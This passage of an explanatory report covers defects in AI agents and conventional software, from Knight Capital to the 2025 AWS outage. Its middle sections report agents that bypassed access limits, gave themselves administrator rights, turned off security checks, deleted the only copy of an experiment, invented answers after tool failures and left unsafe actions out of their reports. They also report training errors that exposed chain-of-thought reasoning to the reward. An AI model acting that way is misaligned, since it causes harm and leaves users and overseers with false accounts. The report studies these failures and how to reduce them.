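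The survey is more informative where it differs from the bug reports. The sample contained only 5 faults in logging and monitoring and 11 in tool calling, yet developers rated both kinds among the most relevant. Some also described problems that the classification did not cover well. Models produced output that was correctly formatted but wrong for the task. Agents kept calling outside services after they had finished, until they hit a usage limit. Workflows got stuck waiting for a person's approval, or went ahead without a required check. Such problems are hard to trace to a faulty line of code, which may be why they rarely appear in repositories.

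*When Agents Fail* examines the defects that developers encounter when they build agents with these frameworks. Most of its 1,268 posts and pieces of code come from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another for help. The rest come from GitHub and the forums of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The study excludes the frameworks' own repositories. Logic errors, such as a missing condition or a function unsuited to the task, were the most common type of defect, at 23% on Stack Overflow and 30% on GitHub.

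The studies agree that many of the defects in agents are familiar from ordinary software. Zhang and colleagues attribute 52% of their bugs to general programming faults, most often a case the programmer had not handled, and 22% to faults specific to agents. Race conditions, which caused fatal overdoses in the Therac-25, also occur in agents. For example, AutoGen saved an agent's state without waiting for each save to finish, so the saves took effect in the wrong order. Good conventional engineering would prevent many of these defects.

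All three studies also found many defects where a program has to interpret a model's reply or keep up with changes to a third-party library. An agent connects to outside components like these in more places than most programs do, and its developer doesn't control them.

The exact percentages are less reliable. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* attributes 28% of faults to mismatched data, while *When Agents Fail* attributes about 2% of the problems on Stack Overflow to errors in data format. The figures probably differ because the first paper counts mismatches between any two components, while the second counts only those in data going into or out of the model. Both repository studies also drew bugs from AutoGen and CrewAI, so their agreement is not entirely independent.

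These figures do not show how often deployed agents fail, because bug trackers do not record successful runs. The studies also do not measure harm, since they count a typo in a manual and a defect that could charge a customer twice as one defect each.

Bug reports also favour failures that people notice. *When Agents Fail* classed 61% of the Stack Overflow problems as crashes and 1.6% as silent failures. The silent share was 5.6% on GitHub, in a much smaller sample. The true share could be far higher, because people do not ask for help with failures they have not noticed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their data exclude silent and unreported failures, and say they aimed to classify bugs, not estimate how common they are. The studies are therefore useful for deciding where to look for defects, but not for judging how much risk an agent carries.

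### A reversed sign in training code

Training code is also ordinary software, but a defect in it can affect everything the finished model does. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, which happened at OpenAI. The team was training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue text in a style people preferred, such as a cheerful one.

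People looked at four continuations and picked the best. From their choices, the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which text people would like. It then adjusted GPT-2 to increase this quantity:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a continuation. The probability of that continuation is π under the model in training and ρ under the original model. β sets the strength of the second term, which penalizes drifting away from the original model. Without this penalty, training tends to find text that scores well but makes no sense.

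Somebody reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. Their account is brief, but the arithmetic works if the first reversal applied to the whole of R. That alone would have turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. The second reversal would have made it a penalty again, leaving −r − β log(π/ρ). Training on that quantity pushes the model towards the text that people would rate worst among text that still reads naturally.

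The instructions had told people to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) concludes that the people rating the text should have been able to stop the run, as workers at Toyota can stop a production line by pulling a cord. That seems right, at least when people rate text during training. OpenAI reports that ratings in that arrangement typically came back within about 30 minutes, so a rater could have raised the alarm long before morning.

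### Training defects since 2019

No later publicly known case seems to match this one, in which a defect trained a model directly towards its worst-rated output. But other defects have changed what gets rewarded in training, and some affected released products.

One defect was in an experiment on whether training with human feedback teaches models to mislead people. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique on the website ICLR Blogposts, examined a part in which a model answered questions about a story. The reward model was not given the story, so it could not determine which answers were correct and probably rewarded plausible arguments instead. The code had also cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The model had little chance to learn to answer correctly, so the experiment is weak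 evidence about training that works as intended.

The cases in released products involve a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Developers check this text for bad behaviour and try not to grade it during training, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

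OpenAI made a similar mistake, investigated it, and concluded that it was unlikely to have made the models' reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing and judged that it removed about 80% of the added concern. OpenAI has also introduced a system to detect such errors automatically. Automatic detection is probably more useful here than a cord for human raters, because the 2019 model's defect was obvious from its output, while slightly less candid reasoning is hard to distinguish from any other reasoning.

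## How agents turn errors into unsafe actions and false reports

Many of the defects described so far reach a running agent as an error message about, for example, a missing file or a refused login. A conventional program handles an error the way its programmer specified, and usually stops if the programmer specified nothing. Stopping can do great damage, as it did on Ariane 5, but it keeps the program from taking further actions. An agent may keep going after an error, for example by looking for another password when a login is refused.

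An agent often continues after an error, because the model receives the error message and chooses the next action. Suppose the online shop asks its agent to summarise a sales file and the computer returns "permission denied". Somebody may have set the permissions wrongly, in which case the shop would welcome a workaround, or somebody may have locked the file on purpose. The message is the same in both cases, and a model trained to finish tasks may well choose the workaround.

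*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) defines an accidental meltdown as unsafe or harmful behaviour in response to a harmless error, with no attacker involved. The paper suggests that developers have optimised agents to complete tasks but put too few constraints on how agents recover from errors. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the Cornell University experiment measured the agents' behaviour and did not examine their training.

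### The Cornell experiment

The researchers gave agents simple tasks, such as summarising a file or analysing data at a web address, and deliberately caused errors that interfered with the work, a method called fault injection. They tested four agent systems at length: OpenAI's Codex, Claw Code, Magentic-One and the HAL Generalist Agent. These systems ran on eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, though most runs used GPT-5. A pilot of 80 runs used Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

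Of 2,000 runs with a simulated error, 1,297 (65%) contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The affected runs averaged two such behaviours. Excluding the Claude Code pilot, the rate depended heavily on which error was simulated.

| Simulated error | Runs | Runs with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website refuses because of too many requests | 180 | 92% |
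| File needs administrator rights | 180 | 89% |
| File is missing | 180 | 81% |
| Permission denied | 180 | 80% |
| Web page is missing | 840 | 70% |
| Web page arrives incomplete | 180 | 14% |
| Software package is missing | 180 | 11% |

The two rates were probably low because of what the user asked. In the task with the missing package, the user wanted to know whether a script had run, so "no" was a complete answer. An agent that had to summarise a missing file could not complete its task by reporting the failure.

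Some agents searched through unrelated files and websites, tried to bypass access limits, or gave themselves administrator rights. Others turned off security checks on a connection, disclosed confidential content, or claimed results they did not have. In one run, a website repeatedly refused an agent's request for a data file. The agent widened its search until it found the site owner's CV, then e-mailed the owner at the address listed there to ask for the file. The e-mail tool was simulated, so the owner received nothing.

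A trial run during the study's preparation did have consequences outside the experiment. An agent looking for a nonexistent text file on a researcher's website read every text file in the researcher's public code. One contained a well-known set of AI safety test questions, including requests for instructions on making a biological weapon. The OpenAI account behind the agent lost access, and the matter eventually reached the university's administration and campus security.

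Agents disclosed only 51% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours in their final message to the user. Some of the undisclosed behaviours were just plans or failed attempts, which an agent has less reason to mention. But agents also left out 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviours they carried out successfully. A user who reads only the final message would often not know that anything needs checking or undoing.

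More capable models may make this worse. Jha and colleagues found that five of the 13 kinds of behaviour became more common with each more capable GPT model, and that letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not reduce the overall rate. The trend across models is tentative because they had fewer runs for the other models.

Making agents give up early, as ordinary software does, would also stop many runs that would otherwise succeed. Jha and colleagues calculated that a limit of ten steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns but cut off 11% of the successful runs without errors. A limit of three steps would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns but cut off half the successful runs.

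### What the 65% measures

For comparison, the researchers applied the same grading to 406 successful runs of the same tasks without an error. They found one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity, so the grading does not just penalise normal work. However, the comparison leaves out error-free runs that failed, and many of the tasks with errors could not be completed as asked. It is good evidence that agents behave differently when blocked, but it doesn't separate the effect of an error message from that of an impossible task.

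A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the runs. Human experts checked its labels on 260 behaviours and agreed with 96.5% of the categories and 89% of the severity ratings. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, regraded 150 of the affected runs and found a meltdown in 82% of them. Applying that rate to all 1,297 affected runs would still leave meltdowns in 53% of the 2,000 runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives a general reason to distrust such graders. Advani tested five models on distinguishing customer-service agents' real successes from their false claims of success. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the agents' confident closing messages misled them. The Cornell grader mostly had the easier job of finding actions recorded in the log, so this weakness matters most for one of its 13 categories, false or unsupported claims.

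The definition of "unsafe" is a bigger problem than the grader, because the 65% doesn't measure how often agents caused damage. A medium rating covers actions that an agent only planned or was blocked from taking, and it can cover advising the user to loosen a file's permissions.

Researchers also disagree about which workarounds are wrong. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, normally prevented agents from repairing a file's permissions. When they lifted that restriction, the share of permission-error tasks that the model DeepSeek-V4 solved rose from 10% to 82%, which they counted as recovery. The Cornell scheme, by contrast, rates successfully changing access to a protected file as high severity. Whether such a change is a repair or a breach depends on what the file's owner wanted, which neither test could determine from the agent's actions alone.

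In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a narrower definition of harm and found far less of it. They audited 2,518 runs of programming, computer-use and science tasks without adding errors of their own, and flagged 65 unsafe actions. Three quarters of these were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

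Broad permissions probably raised the Cornell rate too. Codex, Claw Code and Claude Code had full access to files and commands, and in the permission-denied task administrator rights required no password. Jha and colleagues argue that many people run agents this way. In *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues measured how much the setup matters. They used harmless tasks with no injected errors but with opportunities to overstep, such as tidying a folder that contained the only backup of some credentials. Three permissive products overstepped their task in 5 to 28% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, did so in 0.2 to 4.5%. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from 1% to 28% across products.

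A more restrictive setup would therefore probably have lowered the 65% rate considerably. It would have had less effect on the rates for web errors, which were also high, because an agent needs no special permission to search the public web for someone's contact details.

### An error page that became an industry report

An agent can also mistake an error for data. In one Cornell run, the agent received a web search page in place of a missing dataset, read the page's code as if it were a table, and reported findings from it.

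*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) calls such behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into coherent, fitting but false output. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that connects language models to WhatsApp and Discord and carries out about 40 scheduled jobs. Every night, one job asked a language model to pick out interesting signals from about 290 notes, saved the replies, and then asked a model to combine them into a digest for the user.

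One night a note contained a malformed character from a web page. The character interrupted the program writing the request to the model, so only part of the request was sent. The receiving program could not read it and returned "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON". A logging function printed the error messages to the same output channel as the model's replies, so the job saved them as signals. The job then sent the second request, which was for a model to find connections among the signals. The model produced a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that did not exist. The assistant delivered this analysis to the user as a routine digest, while every automated test was passing.

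Wu's most important repair was a small change that sent the diagnostic messages to the operating system's separate channel for errors, which kept them out of the model's input. Wu also made the job clean up malformed characters and told the model not to invent facts, but regards such instructions as the last line of defence.

Three other incidents in the study were of this kind. In one, a system alert stayed in the chat history, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the user to change a security setting. In another, the assistant announced a software release that never happened. In the third, a weekly review job could not reach its model, and a simple script instead sent leftover headings as if they were the review and recorded that the model had written them.

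That last case weakens Wu's claim that this kind of failure is specific to systems built on language models. The Therac-25 also displayed a believable dose of 6 units after a massive overdose. Language models, however, can add an explanation to the false result, which makes people less likely to check it.

### Why hidden errors produce false answers

Controlled experiments support Wu's account of how this happens. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents 2,100 times on tasks with a planned fault and compared each final answer with the correct one. Between 6 and 26% of runs, depending on the agent, ended in a confident wrong answer. The type of fault mattered more than the agent. When a tool returned partial data as if it were complete, 38% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, compared with 15% when the computer denied access. After a denial, 78% of runs ended in an honest failure, such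 as a report that the data were unavailable.

In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The agents rarely questioned such data. In 91% of runs with partial or malformed data, they retried the request at most once.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) found an even sharper contrast in tests mainly of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the study's standard instructions, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but left the requested value blank, the model gave a false value or a false excuse 45% of the time. None of the nine agent frameworks examined in the study tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

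They then required the model to begin each answer by stating whether the retrieval had worked. Across all types of failure, dishonest answers fell from 14% to under 1%. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) similarly reports that permission to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70% to 18%. Models apparently report failure much more often when they have an acceptable way to do so, which fits the low rate in the Cornell task where "no" was a complete answer.

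Telling an agent to report missing data works only if the agent can notice that data is missing. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. This reduced false answers after explicit errors but not after partial results, because an incomplete table can look exactly like a complete one.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The false industry report was one of 22 incidents that Wu documented between April and June 2026. All were silent failures that automated indicators did not show at first. Only four involved invented content. Eight, the largest group, involved skipped operating steps or misleading diagnostic tools. In five, programs had suppressed an error or removed the useful part of it. Another four came from false assumptions about inputs or installation, and one came from a quirk of the operating system.

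The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the shortest, the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file whose name the assistant's software reserved for a control signal. The note switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a fixed code. Another program removed that code before delivery, so the user received nothing. In the longest, the operating system was blocking backups to an external drive. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked as if nothing was wrong.

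Wu found that failures went unnoticed longest where no tests ran, such as between two programs or between the code and the operating system, rather than where the code was most complex. FirstEnergy's diagnostics had missed its frozen alarm program in much the same way.

People discovered roughly 70% of the failures by reading what the assistant sent them and noticing, for example, that a digest was shallow or had not arrived. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 checks on its rules and settings. Failures that a test caught in time did not count as silent incidents, so the 70% figure understates how much the tests caught. However, 67 of the checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time.

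Midway through the study, Wu audited the first 15 incidents. The checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, although they gave partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Checks added afterwards could fully or largely prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

Wu's method of selecting incidents made the 0% almost certain, since a failure the checks prevented would not have become an incident, so it is weak evidence of how many failures the checks prevented overall. The 87% is more informative, but it is the operators' own judgement of their repairs and covers only failures they already knew about. New kinds of silent failure kept appearing at a roughly constant rate.

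All these figures come from one system on one computer. Wu designed and runs the system, and Anthropic's Claude helped build it, write the incident reports and draft the paper. No independent reviewer classified the incidents. The study also cannot include failures that nobody has noticed yet, and some of those may already have lasted longer than 60 days. Wu acknowledges these limits and notes that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive owner.

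Larger studies at least confirm that agents often fail without any visible sign. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed programming and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs and found that in nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed to have done something it had not. The share was 3% in telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not explain the whole gap.

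## How a small defect causes large harm

A silent failure is dangerous because a defect usually does more damage the longer it runs. Time is one of five factors that together give a rough estimate of the damage:

expected harm = number of copies × actions per copy per hour × chance that an action is wrong × cost of a wrong action × hours until stopped

Suppose the online shop runs 20 copies of an agent that pays refunds. Each copy handles 30 requests an hour and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. A wrong refund costs $50 on average, and the shop checks its accounts after 10 hours. The expected harm is 20 × 30 × 0.001 × $50 × 10, or $300. If somebody enters the wrong currency in a shared settings file, every refund is wrong and the expected harm rises to $300,000.

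The number of agents with the same defect is easy to underestimate. A company can start twenty new copies of an agent in minutes, and all of them will have the same defects, whereas twenty new clerks would take weeks to hire and would make different mistakes. If the defect is in a framework, other companies' agents that use the framework have it too.

A defect can do more harm in a system that takes more actions per hour, partly because more happens before anyone can react. A clerk who pays refunds in the wrong currency may notice the mistake after the third customer, before much money is lost.

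Better models and more testing mainly reduce the chance that an action is wrong. With an ordinary defect, this chance is rarely steady. It may stay close to 0 for years, then jump to nearly 1 once something activates the faulty code.

The harm from a wrong action depends largely on what the agent has permission to do and whether anyone can undo the action. The time it takes to stop the errors includes noticing the problem, finding its source and switching off the last faulty copy. With a silent failure, noticing alone can take weeks, as it did with Wu's personal assistant.

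Because the factors multiply, cutting any one of them tenfold cuts the total tenfold. If the shop cannot get its agent's error rate below 1 in 1,000, checking its accounts every hour can still reduce the expected harm as much as using a model ten times more reliable.

### Where the formula fails

A thousand wrong actions sometimes do less than a thousand times the harm of one, contrary to the formula's assumption. Once an agent has emptied the customer table, deleting the same rows again does no further harm.

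Defects are more worrying when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. A hospital that loses its booking system can send patients to other hospitals in the city, unless they all use the same system and lose it on the same morning. A company can absorb a loss of $300 a day for years, but losing the same total in one morning might leave it unable to pay its suppliers.

An average also hides rare disasters. Pan and colleagues use a shorter version of the formula, the chance of a violation times its expected severity, and warn that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 wrong actions cost $10 each and the other costs $1 million. The average cost is about $1,010. But a tester who examines 100 wrong actions has a 90% chance of seeing only $10 ones, and would then estimate the average at $10.

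The formula is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting how bad the worst day will be.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers had missed an update. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

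Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, which did no harm as long as nothing activated it.

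In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, starting on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

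When the programme opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own.

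In terms of the formula, Knight's servers together made about 5.3 million trades an hour for 0.75 hours, and nearly all of these trades were wrong. Dividing the $460 million loss by the number of trades gives an average loss of about $115 per trade. An error of that size is small, but Knight repeated it so quickly that it lost roughly $170,000 a second.

Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit the damage. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If the positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. Senior staff saw the account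 filling up when the market opened, but their monitoring program sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

In one attempted repair, staff made the problem worse by returning to the previous version of the code, which is often a sensible response to a bad update. The previous version contained the defect, so when staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, flagged orders activated Power Peg on those servers too.

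In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades while the price moved by more than 10%. Its own buying and selling probably made its later trades more expensive, so the loss was not a simple sum of separate errors. Other traders with no connection to Knight's software also received better or worse prices than they would have otherwise.

The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also criticised Knight's response to an earlier loss. In October 2011, a trading desk kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added safeguards to that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the 2012 case, according to the SEC (2013). The settlement was a small fraction of the 2012 loss, which had already given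 brokerages a strong reason to check their servers.

### When backups fail together

Extra copies can reduce harm if they serve as backups, but a common-cause failure disables them all at once, as happened with Ariane 5's two measuring units.

A simple calculation shows how much a shared cause matters. Let p be the chance that one copy fails. Let β be the fraction of its failures that have a cause affecting both copies. The chance that both fail is then approximately

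βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers shared causes, which disable both copies at once. The second covers both copies failing for separate reasons. If p is 1% and the copies share no causes of failure, both fail 0.01% of the time. If β is 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is about 0.008%, so both copies fail about 0.11% of the time, roughly eleven times as often as with no shared causes.

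A third copy barely helps, because the shared causes disable it as well. The chance that all three fail is still about 0.1%, compared with 0.0001% if the copies were fully independent. When shared causes account for most of the risk, removing one of them helps more than adding another copy.

### Agents built on the same model

For agents, the obvious shared cause is the model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured the model's effect using simple retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. One agent passed its work to another, and ordinary code rather than a model scored both agents.

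In 6,000 of these tasks, both agents ran on the same small Mistral model. One failed 39.4% of the time and the other 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3% of tasks, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%, which corresponds to a β of about 95%.

Part of this overlap could come from the test's setup, in which a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder, but most of it cannot. When the researchers ran two copies of the Mistral model side by side, without letting them see each other's work, both still failed on 83 to 85% of the tasks where either failed.

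Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap but did not remove it. With a Google model of similar reliability, both agents failed on 33% of tasks, compared with the 14% expected if their failures were independent. Choosing a model from another company, rather than a different model from the same company, made no consistent difference. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that counting providers or model families may overstate the diversity of a set of models.

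These were small models that failed often, so little can be inferred from the exact figures about the best current agents. In another test, the stronger Grok 4.5 did the first step and failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks. The second agent, still the Mistral model, failed on all 33, compared with about two expected by chance. But the second agent depended on Grok's output, so this result may mostly reflect errors passed on from Grok.

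Adding more agents on the same model does not solve the problem. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had small models answer factual questions and measured ρ, the correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. They estimated how many independent forecasters N agents are worth as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

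Agents on the same model had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.68, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. This number can't exceed 1/ρ, so even a thousand agents would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5. Across different models ρ was 0.40, and ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2. The study covers answers to questions, not actions, but a company that has ten copies of a model vote on whether a deletion is safe would probably face the same problem.

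*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises a serious objection to how researchers measure shared defects. It found that the apparent excess agreement between models can almost vanish when an analyst chooses a different baseline for independence. Suppose half of the tasks in a test are trivial and half are impossible. Two unrelated systems will fail on the same half, and an analyst who treats all tasks as equally hard will conclude that the systems share a defect.

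The objection matters less to someone who relies on a backup, because two agents that fail together leave no protection, whatever the reason. However, it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A different model may help if the agents share a blind spot, but if the task is too hard or the instructions are unclear, the owner has to change the task.

### Forty-eight versions of one program

An older way to avoid shared defects is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most of the versions produce. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would explain.

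In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents in place of the programmers. They combined five agent products, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed an entry test. They then ran these 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if their errors were independent.

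Most of the faulty programs made a geometric mistake. They had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger. Changing the agent or the programming language did not reliably prevent this error.

Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because one program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the first average. Voting removed the errors of a single bad program, but the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, probably because at least two members shared the same mistake.

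### Retries and overloaded services

A defect in one program can also disable a service that many other programs use. The cause is often an ordinary safety measure, retrying failed requests. Most programs do this because many failures are brief, but if the service failed because it was overloaded, the retries add to the load.

*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and the senders repeat those a second later, on top of 10,100 new ones. The server now receives 10,200 requests and rejects 200, and the excess keeps growing. If the server crashes, its traffic moves to the remaining servers and can overload them too. Even if new requests later fall to 9,000 a second, the service may not recover, because handling the rejected requests can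 take up much of its capacity.

Retries multiply when several layers of software each make their own. Suppose a database is overloaded, and each of three layers between it and the user tries a failed request up to four times. Each of the top layer's four attempts causes four in the middle layer, and each of those causes four in the bottom layer. One click can therefore send 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests to the overloaded database.

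An agent can add a fourth layer of retries. After the harness has used up its retries, the model receives an error message and may make the same tool call again. If the model makes the call four times in all, the 64 requests become 256.

Agents also retry carelessly when a retry could duplicate an action rather than overload a system. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in simulated applications and found that, in about half of the runs with a deliberately introduced fault, the models mishandled it. For example, an agent may repeat a change to data without checking whether the first attempt worked. This does not always cause harm, since the application may refuse the duplicate or the second change may have no effect.

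Faulty crawlers have already caused a related problem for websites. AI companies use these programs to download web pages automatically for training data. In 2024 Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported that a bug had made one AI crawler download the same files over and over. It downloaded 73 terabytes in May, including almost 10 in a single day, and the extra traffic cost Read the Docs more than $5,000. These downloads succeeded, so they were not retries, and a crawler is much simpler than an agent, but this crawler also had no effective limit on repetition.

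The standard remedy for harmful retries is to wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. The program should also vary each delay at random so that thousands of programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at the same moment. Google also recommends a maximum number of attempts per request and a limit for the whole server, such as 60 retries a minute. Retrying in only one layer keeps retries from multiplying across layers, and a program should never retry a request that cannot succeed, such as one in the wrong format. A stricter measure is a circuit breaker, which temporarily cuts off calls to a failing service.

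The Amazon Web Services guidance *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* gives similar advice. It recommends retries for idempotent services, where repeating a request, such as one to set a delivery address, has no further effect.

An agent's harness has to enforce these limits and count attempts across the whole task. If it resets the count for every tool call, the model can exceed the limit by calling the tool again.

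### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a defect at Amazon Web Services (AWS) disrupted a large number of online services for more than 14 hours. heise online's *AWS Outage* reported that it crippled the messaging service Signal for hours and interrupted Amazon's own video streaming. The defect was in conventional automation, not in an AI agent, though an agent was involved in a separate AWS incident in December 2025. The October outage is still relevant because it shows how much can depend on one piece of software that makes changes without a person's approval.

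AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory computers use to find a service's network address. DynamoDB, an Amazon database service, runs on many machines, so its directory entries change constantly. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, carried out the plans. They ran in separate locations so that if one failed, the others could continue.

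Before it started, and only then, each Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. While it worked through its list, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, then replaced this plan with its own older one. At the same time, the second Enactor was deleting old plans in a routine clean-up, and it deleted the one that had just taken effect. This left the directory with no address for DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia region.

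This was a race condition, like the Therac-25's. It left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. The backup Enactors gave no protection because the defect was in how they interacted. A single Enactor could not have had this conflict, although it would have been more vulnerable to a local power cut.

Engineers identified the cause within an hour and restored the directory at 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the outage began. The disruption continued for almost 12 more hours.

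One reason was a failure in EC2, the service through which AWS rents out computers. A management program had to check in with each physical machine every few minutes, and these checks depended on DynamoDB. During the outage the checks failed, and the program gradually lost its registrations with the machines. When DynamoDB recovered, the program tried to register so many machines that the attempts expired before it could finish them. Each expired attempt created more work, and AWS describes the result as "congestive collapse". AWS had no established procedure for this, but engineers eventually cleared the queue by limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

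The recovery then caused problems elsewhere. New computers started before their network connections worked. An automatic health check treated the resulting errors as signs of failure and repeatedly removed healthy equipment. This left some customers with too little capacity until engineers switched off part of the automatic response.

The outage also exposed dependencies that customers could hardly have known about. Some users of Redshift, another Amazon database service, could not run queries in any region, because Redshift looked up their accounts through Northern Virginia. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed. But the system returned wrong answers instead of failing, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

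A company that runs agents therefore cannot reliably judge its exposure to such an event from the number of copies in the harm formula. The shop could use two models from different developers and still lose both if both services ran in the same cloud region. In October, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although recent changes were slow to reach them. Rented computers that were already running also kept working.

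After the outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition and add protection against wrong plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity the automatic health response can remove, and better controls on incoming work when queues grow long. Such a limit can contain the damage from undiscovered defects. Knight's $2 million limit might have done this if it had been able to stop an order.

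## Agents that deleted data or reached the wrong systems

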